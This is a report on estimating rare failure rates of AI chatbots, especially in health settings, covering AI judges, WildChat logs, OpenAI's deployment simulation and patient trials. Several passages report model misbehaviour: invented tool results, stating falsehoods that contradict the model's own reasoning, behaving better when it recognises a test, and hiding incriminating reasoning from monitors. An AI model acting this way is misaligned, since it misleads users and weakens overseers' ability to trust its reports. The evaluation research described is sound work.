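Changing the unit of counting can have a similar effect. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, which reports on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), possible signs of problems such as psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. The percentage of messages is lower because someone in crisis also sends messages about other things. A service planning for the number of people it may need to help should use the percentage of users.

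### What six at-risk conversations can show

The clinicians who read the random sample of 600 conversations didn't know what the judge or the classifier had decided. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations that needed them. With no failures in 600, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations.

That bound is less strict than it sounds. Only about 1% of conversations call for crisis resources, so a chatbot that never offered them would fail in only about 1% of conversations. For a person at risk, the relevant sample is only six conversations, with no failures, and the exact formula puts the failure rate anywhere up to 39%. (A two-sided interval, which Stamatis and colleagues report for the judge, would go up to 46%.) Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 at-risk conversations without a failure. At the same prevalence, clinicians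 would have to read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

The team also estimated how many failures the whole set of 20,000 conversations might contain. The judge flagged all six at-risk conversations in the random sample, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Dividing the three failures found by 54% gives about 5.5 failures, or 0.028% of conversations. This assumes that the judge catches failures as reliably as it catches other at-risk conversations. The six cases can't confirm that, because Ash handled all of them correctly, and indirect wording that causes Ash to fail may cause the judge to fail too. The calculation also ignores chance variation in the count of three, which is compatible with a long-run average of almost nine.

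Stamatis and colleagues make a good case for using such audits to complement tests before release. Ash and the six other models in the study scored close to 100% on two of the four published safety tests used, so those two were no longer useful for comparing the models. Real users also write things that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed the coded messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

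The audit shows that Ash sometimes fails in this way, and that the chatbot is a useful backup to the classifier, since it offered resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues also acknowledge what they didn't estimate, including the rate among users who refused to share their data. Because they published the count at every stage, readers can calculate the other rates, which they couldn't do from the 0.38% figure alone.

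### Errors by the judge

The medicines company would probably use an AI judge too, since physicians can't read everything. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful sessions, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful sessions that it flags) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone). The share that the judge flags is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

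and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as the standard way to report an AI judge's results.

When a harm is rare, false alarms usually matter more than misses, as with the rare labels in the question profile. If 10 of the 20,000 sessions are harmful, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 9 of them and about 200 harmless ones, so the flagged rate is about 20 times the true one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a single judge can overstate a rare condition and understate a common one. With the error rates above, the flagged rate is too high when prevalence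 is below about 9% and too low when it is above that.

Physicians can remove the false alarms by reading the 209 flagged sessions, but they also need to check the unflagged ones. If they read 600 of those and found no harmful answers, there could still be as many as about 100 among the other 19,000 or so, by the rule of three, and the clinic's limit is 10 in the whole log.

A judge that flags nothing provides almost no information unless someone has measured its sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge, used on live AI agents that carry out transactions, that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, and correcting for the judge's errors can't recover a true rate from a signal that is always zero. If such a judge flags one case in ten, the true share of defects might be 29% to 56%. That range is only illustrative, because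 sensitivity was measured for types of defect rather than single replies.

### Two definitions, 23 times apart

Researchers have to decide what a judge should look for before they can measure its errors. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used an AI classifier to count mental-health conversations in 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. Their narrow definition covered only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while their broad one covered any mention of mental health, even in passing.

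The narrow definition gave 1,317 conversations (0.21%) and the broad one 30,394 (4.90%), a 23-fold difference. If a chatbot had mishandled 13 of these conversations, its failure rate would be 1% under the first definition and 0.04% under the second. To collect 3,000 relevant conversations, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an audit would have to search about 1.4 million WildChat conversations under the narrow definition and about 61,000 under the broad one.

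The 4.90% is also much less certain than its published interval of 4.84% to 4.95% suggests, because the interval covers only sampling error. McBain and colleagues checked the classifier against human reviewers on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. With that specificity, the classifier would flag about 5% of conversations even if none of them concerned mental health. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects for classifier error, gives an estimated prevalence slightly below zero. With a specificity of 98%, the estimate would be 3.4%.

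The study's figures are too inconsistent to show whether the broad count is mostly correct or mostly false alarms. The classifier was right in 67% of the cases it flagged in the validation sample, which implies that about 10% of that sample concerned mental health. The reviewers may have applied a wider definition than either of the two in the main analysis.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three tiers separately: crises, requests for help in clinical terms, and broader emotional or relationship talk. The medicines company could likewise separate questions about a dose the person is about to take from general questions about drugs, and report a count and bound for each.

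### Failures that users never signal

Companies often count complaints instead of paying anyone to read transcripts. In BlenderBot 3's logs, visitors' ratings missed most of the bad replies. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found evidence of a similar problem in WildChat's logs of ChatGPT conversations. They had AI models label 100,000 English conversations, leaving out those tagged as adversarial or explicit. The models labeled 63% as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed.

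Both main figures are probably too high for a medicines demo. The most common pattern, "the walkaway", is an abrupt end to the conversation, but satisfied users also leave without saying anything. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The two AI annotators agreed 94% of the time, but both worked from the same list of signals rather than from the transcripts, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

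Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the design nearly guaranteed this because none of these prompts had a follow-up from the user.

One pattern particularly relevant to patients is what Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", in which the AI gives a wrong answer with full confidence and the user accepts it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Users there are often experts and can run the code to see whether it works, while a patient who gets a plausible but wrong dose has no comparable test.

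Silence from users therefore weakens the rule of three. If a share $s$ of harmful answers leads to a complaint, and a share $k$ of the $n$ sessions is relevant, then a log with no complaints gives the bound

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,k\,s}$$

Suppose a tenth of the 20,000 demo sessions come from people with a real need, as in the earlier example, and 12% of harmful answers lead to a complaint. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers for people with a real need is then 1.25%, which is 25 times the clinic's limit. Without correcting for the share of real users and for unreported harm, the bound would be 0.015%.

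### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

The rule of three uses only the number of clean cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each case by asking the model the same question many times. A question that got a safe answer in the log might get a harmful one 1% of the time. They call this rate the question's elicitation probability, and use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

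In an invented example, the company asks the medicines assistant 1,000 questions 100 times each. The riskiest 1 in 100 questions get a harmful answer at least 1% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10%. The method turns each probability $P$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln P)$, which tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. When it does, $-\ln P$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

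| Riskiest question in | Probability of a harmful answer | $-\ln P$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% (measured) | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10% (measured) | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 32% (forecast) | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 56% (forecast) | 0.58 |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores rather than to two points. They justify this with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which engineers also use to predict floods.

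They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasting up to 90,000 queries from as few as 100. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

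For medicines, a judge would have to grade 100,000 answers, and grading errors could distort the estimate. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of answers at random, a question that never produced a harmful answer would appear to have an elicitation probability of 1%.

The forecast also assumes that the scores of the riskiest questions continue along the same line beyond the range of the test, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in deployment. With a demo, the second assumption will usually fail, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when it does. If the 1,000 test questions include nothing like the earlier dosing question from someone with kidney disease, a line through their scores can't account for it.

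Later work depends on the distribution of queries too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries, but starts from a known distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of rare behaviour vary substantially across prompt distributions and models. The company should therefore take its test questions from the clinic's patients and run them on the clinic's version of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small beta test for this, though neither would reflect later changes in what people ask.

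## How well public chat logs have predicted production behaviour

Forecasting rare failures requires test questions like the ones users will ask, and earlier users' questions are the obvious source. OpenAI has tested this approach with a method it calls deployment simulation. Its researchers take real past conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and measure how often it misbehaves. After the model's release, they compare the forecast with its behaviour in production. They have also tried the method with WildChat, a public demo's log, in place of OpenAI's private logs. This is the most direct test so far of whether such a log can predict a released product's behaviour.

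### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
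3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a fixed definition of each kind of misbehaviour for an AI grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The forecast is the approximation

$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

where $r_c(X)$ is the rate of misbehaviour $c$ once model $X$ is in use, and $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the rate when $X$ answers messages that people sent to the older model $Y$.

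The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so a simulation can't show how users would react to that reply or what would go wrong later in the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The grader, also a GPT-5 model, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with self-harm, and deceptive behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search.

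### Forecasts from OpenAI's own logs

Williams and colleagues mostly measure errors as ratios. If the forecast is $r_1$ and the real rate is $r_2$, the error is

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

so a forecast that is half the real rate and one that is double it both have an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 across the releases and says that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

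The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the team registered them before looking at the results. The team revised them after the model's release, having made the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had inspected the production data used to check them. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
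| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

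In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise that could not have been foreseen from the previous model's rate. In the other five rows, the previous model's rate would have been the better forecast. Simulation came closer in 11 of all 20 categories, but its average score was no better than that of assuming no change, although the team had predicted it would be. Simulation is more useful when rates change. It was the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

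### Comparison with adversarially chosen prompts

OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", real messages that earlier models had answered badly. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, checking whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in the real rate. In the 13 cases where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%).

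The gap is partly due to one category. The challenging prompts never elicited extremist content from any of the models, so they couldn't predict a change in it, and the team counted all three cases as misses. Without those cases, simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the challenging prompts were right 9 times and simulation 8 times, neither much better than chance.

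Challenging prompts are much worse at predicting production rates. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7% of them, about 60 times its production rate of 0.11%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average production traffic. Williams and colleagues could forecast from them only by fitting a line relating three earlier models' scores to those models' production rates. Even then, simulation was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories. The difference in accuracy is just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat it as confirmed because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the results.

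Deployment simulation avoids this problem, which challenging prompts share with red-teaming, because it takes the mix of messages from real use.

### Where the errors came from

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that step 3 would have detected it before release. This is encouraging, but it was the only new misbehaviour that they know of in this period, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation found calculator hacking, but at a rate 21 times too low.

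Two things could have caused this. The simulated environment may have differed from the real product, or GPT-5.4's users may have asked different things from GPT-5.2's. To separate them, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on messages from its own users, which removes the difference in users. The total error is then a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

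The first factor on the right is the effect of the change in users, and the second is the effect of the environment. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the live product's, which it has since fixed. By July 2026, when OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own users' messages, the median error in disallowed content was down to 1.2. But the simulation had changed so much by then that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

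Differences between users could matter far more between a medicines demo and a clinic than they did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Those two models were versions of the same product, released a few months apart, and many of the same people probably used both. A medicines demo and a clinic may have no users in common.

Rates change over time even within one product. In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would improve forecasts.

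The environment would be a bigger problem for an assistant that can look things up in patients' records, because replaying an old conversation properly would require the records as they were that day. OpenAI met a similar problem with coding agents, which read and change files. Williams and colleagues had one AI model imitate the tools' responses, then showed a second model pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. At first, the second model mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it then stood, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The test used OpenAI employees' programming work, and medical records may be harder to reconstruct.

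### Real conversations look less like tests

AI models can often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from production and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment.

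The team also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and in 62% to 76% of conversations from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Such tests could therefore make a model look safer than it is, which is a strong reason to use real conversations, including those from demos.

But demo conversations may have less of this advantage than ordinary ones. Most of the production conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classified as tests involved users informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments, and many demo visitors come to try out the model. The medicines company could use a model to classify a sample of demo sessions in the same way and compare the result with a sample from the clinic.

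### Replacing private logs with WildChat

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could substitute for them. They drew 100,000 random conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, had each model rewrite the last reply in each conversation, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in production. The WildChat conversations dated from 2023 and 2024 and came from self-selected users of a free demo, many of them enthusiasts.

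Forecasts from WildChat had a mean error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. In most categories, the average forecast was within a factor of three of the real rate. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but a company choosing between two versions this way would choose the wrong one more than a third of the time.

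Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the first paper, report a larger version of the same test in their post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They added GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and tracked 19 categories. The two reports' figures differ because they cover different sets of models. For example, the mean error for categories of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour is 2.5 in the first paper and 3.6 in the post.

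| Measure | Result in Sheahan and Carroll |
| --- | --- |
| Range that contains 95% of forecasts | Within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate |
| Correlation between forecast and real rates | 0.65 |
| Slope of the best-fit line | 1.2 (1 would be proportional) |
| Average correlation between predicted and real rankings of the models | 0.57 |

GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when tested on WildChat conversations, at about the same rate as in production. WildChat's users had talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the behaviour couldn't have been in the original conversations. Old logs can therefore reveal a new model's failure if they contain a prompt that triggers it.

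Both reports also tested how accurate an outside evaluator could be without the model's private reasoning, which companies don't normally publish. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error in the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. The error rose most, roughly tripling, for replies that concealed uncertainty, which are hard to detect from the answer alone.

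Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of shared models in the same order, but there were no production rates from the other companies to check either ranking against. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether WildChat measures the serious risks or whether both methods mostly reflect general quality.

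### What the errors mean in practice

A difference of 1.04 orders of magnitude is a factor of $10^{1.04}$, or about 11. If a WildChat simulation predicts a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 110,000 to about 1 in 900, and about one forecast in 20 would be off by more than that.

Suppose the forecast from the medicines demo could be too low by the same factor of 11. The clinic tolerates 1 harmful answer per 2,000 conversations, so the forecast would have to be below about 1 in 22,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 66,000 sessions with no harmful answers. The company has 20,000 such sessions, which give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700. Multiplied by 11, that bound becomes about 1 in 600, which exceeds the clinic's limit.

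This calculation is pessimistic because it combines the worst case for chance with the worst case for the difference in users. However, the margin used for that difference is optimistic, because Sheahan and Carroll measured it between two groups of general chatbot users. OpenAI's rates are also per reply, while the clinic's limit is per conversation.

WildChat did worst in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agentic use, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. This figure can't refer to the ratio defined earlier. That ratio is never below 1, so the six categories would have an average error of at least 37, but the mean across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, is 3.6. Sheahan and Carroll may have compared differences between rates instead, which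 would be larger for common failures. WildChat contains little that resembles agentic work, and two thirds of its conversations have no more than two messages from the user.

Despite the word "agentic", this is relevant to a simple medicines assistant because the six categories include stating false information as fact and concealing uncertainty. Either could harm a patient asking about a dose.

### How an unrepresentative log can predict rough rates

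Sheahan and Carroll write that there was little reason to assume that WildChat would predict production behaviour. It did so partly because the failure rates in their study span four orders of magnitude, so forecasts that are off by a factor of three can still show which failures are common and which are rare. The forecasts were less reliable for comparing models within one category, where the real rates are much closer together.

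The other part is that the same model writes the replies in both cases. If it fails equally often on a given kind of message whoever sends it, only the mix of messages can distort the rate, and

$$\frac{r_{\text{log}}}{r_{\text{product}}} = \frac{\sum_x q_{\text{log}}(x)\,f(x)}{\sum_x q_{\text{product}}(x)\,f(x)} \le \max_x \frac{q_{\text{log}}(x)}{q_{\text{product}}(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of messages of kind $x$ and $f(x)$ is the failure rate for that kind. The log can't overstate the rate by more than the largest ratio between the shares, and swapping the two gives the limit on how far it can understate it.

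Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison of WildChat with Bing Copilot shows how large these ratios might be. Among the least active users, creative writing was about 6 times as common in WildChat, programming about 3 times, and health about 0.7 times. A failure that occurs only in creative writing would therefore look about 6 times as common as it is. The rate of a failure that occurs in every subject would be much less distorted, because the differences partly average out. Errors of a factor of 2 or 3 are therefore about what one would expect, although Copilot isn't ChatGPT and messages also vary within each subject.

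By the same reasoning, the demo could greatly understate the clinic's failure rate. In the invented question profile, kidney disease came up in 0.1% of demo sessions and 4% of clinic conversations. If the assistant failed only on those questions, the demo would understate that rate by a factor of 40. The demo had no sessions in Spanish, so there is no limit on how much it could understate failures in Spanish conversations.

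### What the tests left out

The real rates in both reports come from ChatGPT, a consumer product, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A clinic's assistant would probably run through one of those. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, such as a hospital letter or a photograph of a pill bottle.

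An AI model did all the grading, with the same instructions before and after release. This makes the comparison fair, but the forecast can match the production rate even when both are wrong. For example, if the grader missed half of all harmful replies before and after release, both rates would be half the true rate. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

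Some categories also depend on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the same grader might find fewer failures in the newer model even if it fails just as often.

Simulation also misses very rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could detect in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and notes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million. It therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the lowest detectable rate is higher, about 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three.

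Neither report tested a clinical product, and none of the tracked categories covers a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. The closest categories are self-harm, delusional beliefs and emotional dependence, where the forecasts for GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's own recent logs were off by factors of about 1.5, 1.7 and 3 respectively. In the last two, the real rate was higher than the forecast.

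## From good answers to good outcomes for patients

OpenAI forecasts how often a model will write a bad reply. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show whether patients are better off, because a good reply helps only if the patient can use it.

Suppose a woman asks the medicines assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It tells her that most adults can, preferably with food. She thanks it and leaves, and a physician who later reads the transcript rates the answer acceptable. But she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and didn't think to mention it. Taking both drugs can cause serious bleeding, and if she ends up in hospital, the log won't show it because it stops when she leaves the conversation.

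For the conversation to help her, she has to give the relevant facts ($F$), the assistant has to answer correctly ($A$), she has to understand the answer ($U$), and she has to act on it ($D$). The probability of all four is

$$P(F)\,P(A \mid F)\,P(U \mid F, A)\,P(D \mid F, A, U)$$

With hypothetical values of 70%, 95%, 80% and 75%, the product is about 40%. A physician who grades the replies against what patients typed would report a figure close to 95%.

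The 40% overstates the assistant's benefit, because some of those patients would have done the right thing without it, perhaps by phoning a pharmacist, and the log doesn't show how many.

### A randomised trial with the public

Bean and colleagues measured several of these steps separately. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

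The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses per group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
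| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group succeeded. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with an average of 56% for the models alone and 20% expected from guessing. They tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

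A demo log corresponds to the middle row of the table. On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by 26 percentage points between the scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. Someone reading the transcripts would see the models mention a relevant condition in 69% of cases, but couldn't tell that about half or more of those participants didn't name one.

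To find out why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A physician could find the chatbots' mistakes in a log, but would have no scenario to show what a real visitor had left out.

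The later loss came partly from participants having to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so their choices were barely better than chance.

Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users ended up listing the fewest relevant conditions on average. These differences between models may be due to chance. If they aren't, a company that chose a model based on transcripts would have picked the one that helped its users least.

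### What exams and simulated patients missed

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

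They also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success. The team added these tests after registering the study, so they are more exploratory than the main result.

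Simulated patients can also be too easy to help. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared them with real patients who had depression. More than 40% of the real patients were still describing their problem throughout the first 16 turns of a conversation, while the simulated ones had mostly begun to move past it by about the third turn.

Better simulators are possible. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The team, mostly from the health technology company Verily, then built a simulator that separately sets a patient's medical facts, emotional state, strategy and style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right only 55% of the time.

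Matos and colleagues used five simulated personalities and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians, and found that a patient's style could significantly change how urgent four AI models judged a case to be. *BayesBench* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a test on 100 cases, models could infer that a patient was exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but they didn't reliably correct for it when judging urgency. So logs from a demo whose visitors write calmly and clearly may be weak evidence of how a model would judge patients who don't. Still, Matos and colleagues tested whether simulated conversations look real, not whether they predict what real patients will do afterwards.

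### People with real symptoms

Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues were pretending to be patients, and Reiter's blog post *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* gives reasons to doubt that pretend patients behave like real ones. Real patients care much more about the answer and often have prior knowledge and preconceptions. They could therefore do better or worse than the participants. A patient in pain may try harder, but has to work out which facts are relevant, whereas the participants had read an account that contained them.

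The models were also from 2024. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. They say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), a Google team, studied people with real symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, they offered Fitbit users in the United States one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two covered the standard points of a medical history, such as when the symptom started and what made it worse, and two chose their own questions. Users could report a healthcare provider's diagnosis either straight away or two weeks later. The team counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its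 top five suggestions.

Accuracy in the four versions that asked questions was on average 27.57% higher than in the version that let the user lead. The versions that took a standard history were correct 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement from asking questions is good evidence that a chatbot can recover some of the facts that people leave out. The medicines assistant could do the same by asking what else the person takes before it answers.

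The chatbot also beat physicians who read the same conversations with its suggestions removed, although they couldn't ask the patient anything themselves.

The earlier trial's 34.5% is based on what people wrote down after their conversations. Breda and colleagues contrast their results with that low figure and attribute it largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users, but the closest equivalent to a chatbot's own list of suggestions is the 69% in the middle row of the table. SymptomAI didn't measure whether users picked the right diagnosis from the list or acted sensibly on it.

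The accuracy figures also come from a small part of the sample. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 finished a conversation and only 1,228 (3% of those enrolled) supplied a usable diagnosis. Those 1,228 were similar in age, gender and type of illness to everyone who finished a conversation, but they don't include people who recovered without seeing a provider or people who gave up. If long interviews drove away people with vague complaints, the versions that asked questions would look more accurate than they were for everyone who started.

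The team checked its results on 1,509 people from a general survey panel and found similar accuracy, at 72.6%. Those people described their symptoms in a structured survey, so this result is better evidence of how well the model diagnoses than of how well it interviews.

### Understanding a reply and acting on it

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), an analysis of more than 84,000 real conversations, suggests that a company can't check whether patients understand its assistant just by running a readability formula on the log. Length, readability and variety of vocabulary could not individually explain where users had trouble. The trouble depended on what users were trying to do and on how the demands of a reply combined. For example, a patient might cope with a long answer or an unfamiliar drug name, but not with both while deciding whether to skip a dose.

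Asking users to rate replies doesn't settle the matter either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patient-style questions. The physicians clearly rated some chatbots above others, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete. This is weak evidence, since there were only ten laypeople and they averaged about 25 years old, but it is consistent with the unreliable ratings in the BlenderBot 3 logs.

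There is less evidence about what patients do next. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 patients used Google's AMIE chatbot a few days before an appointment while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a session, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. By the rule of three, seeing no stopped sessions in 100 is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 3%. The patients were also about to see a clinician, so an error was less likely to affect their health than it would be for someone relying on a chatbot alone.

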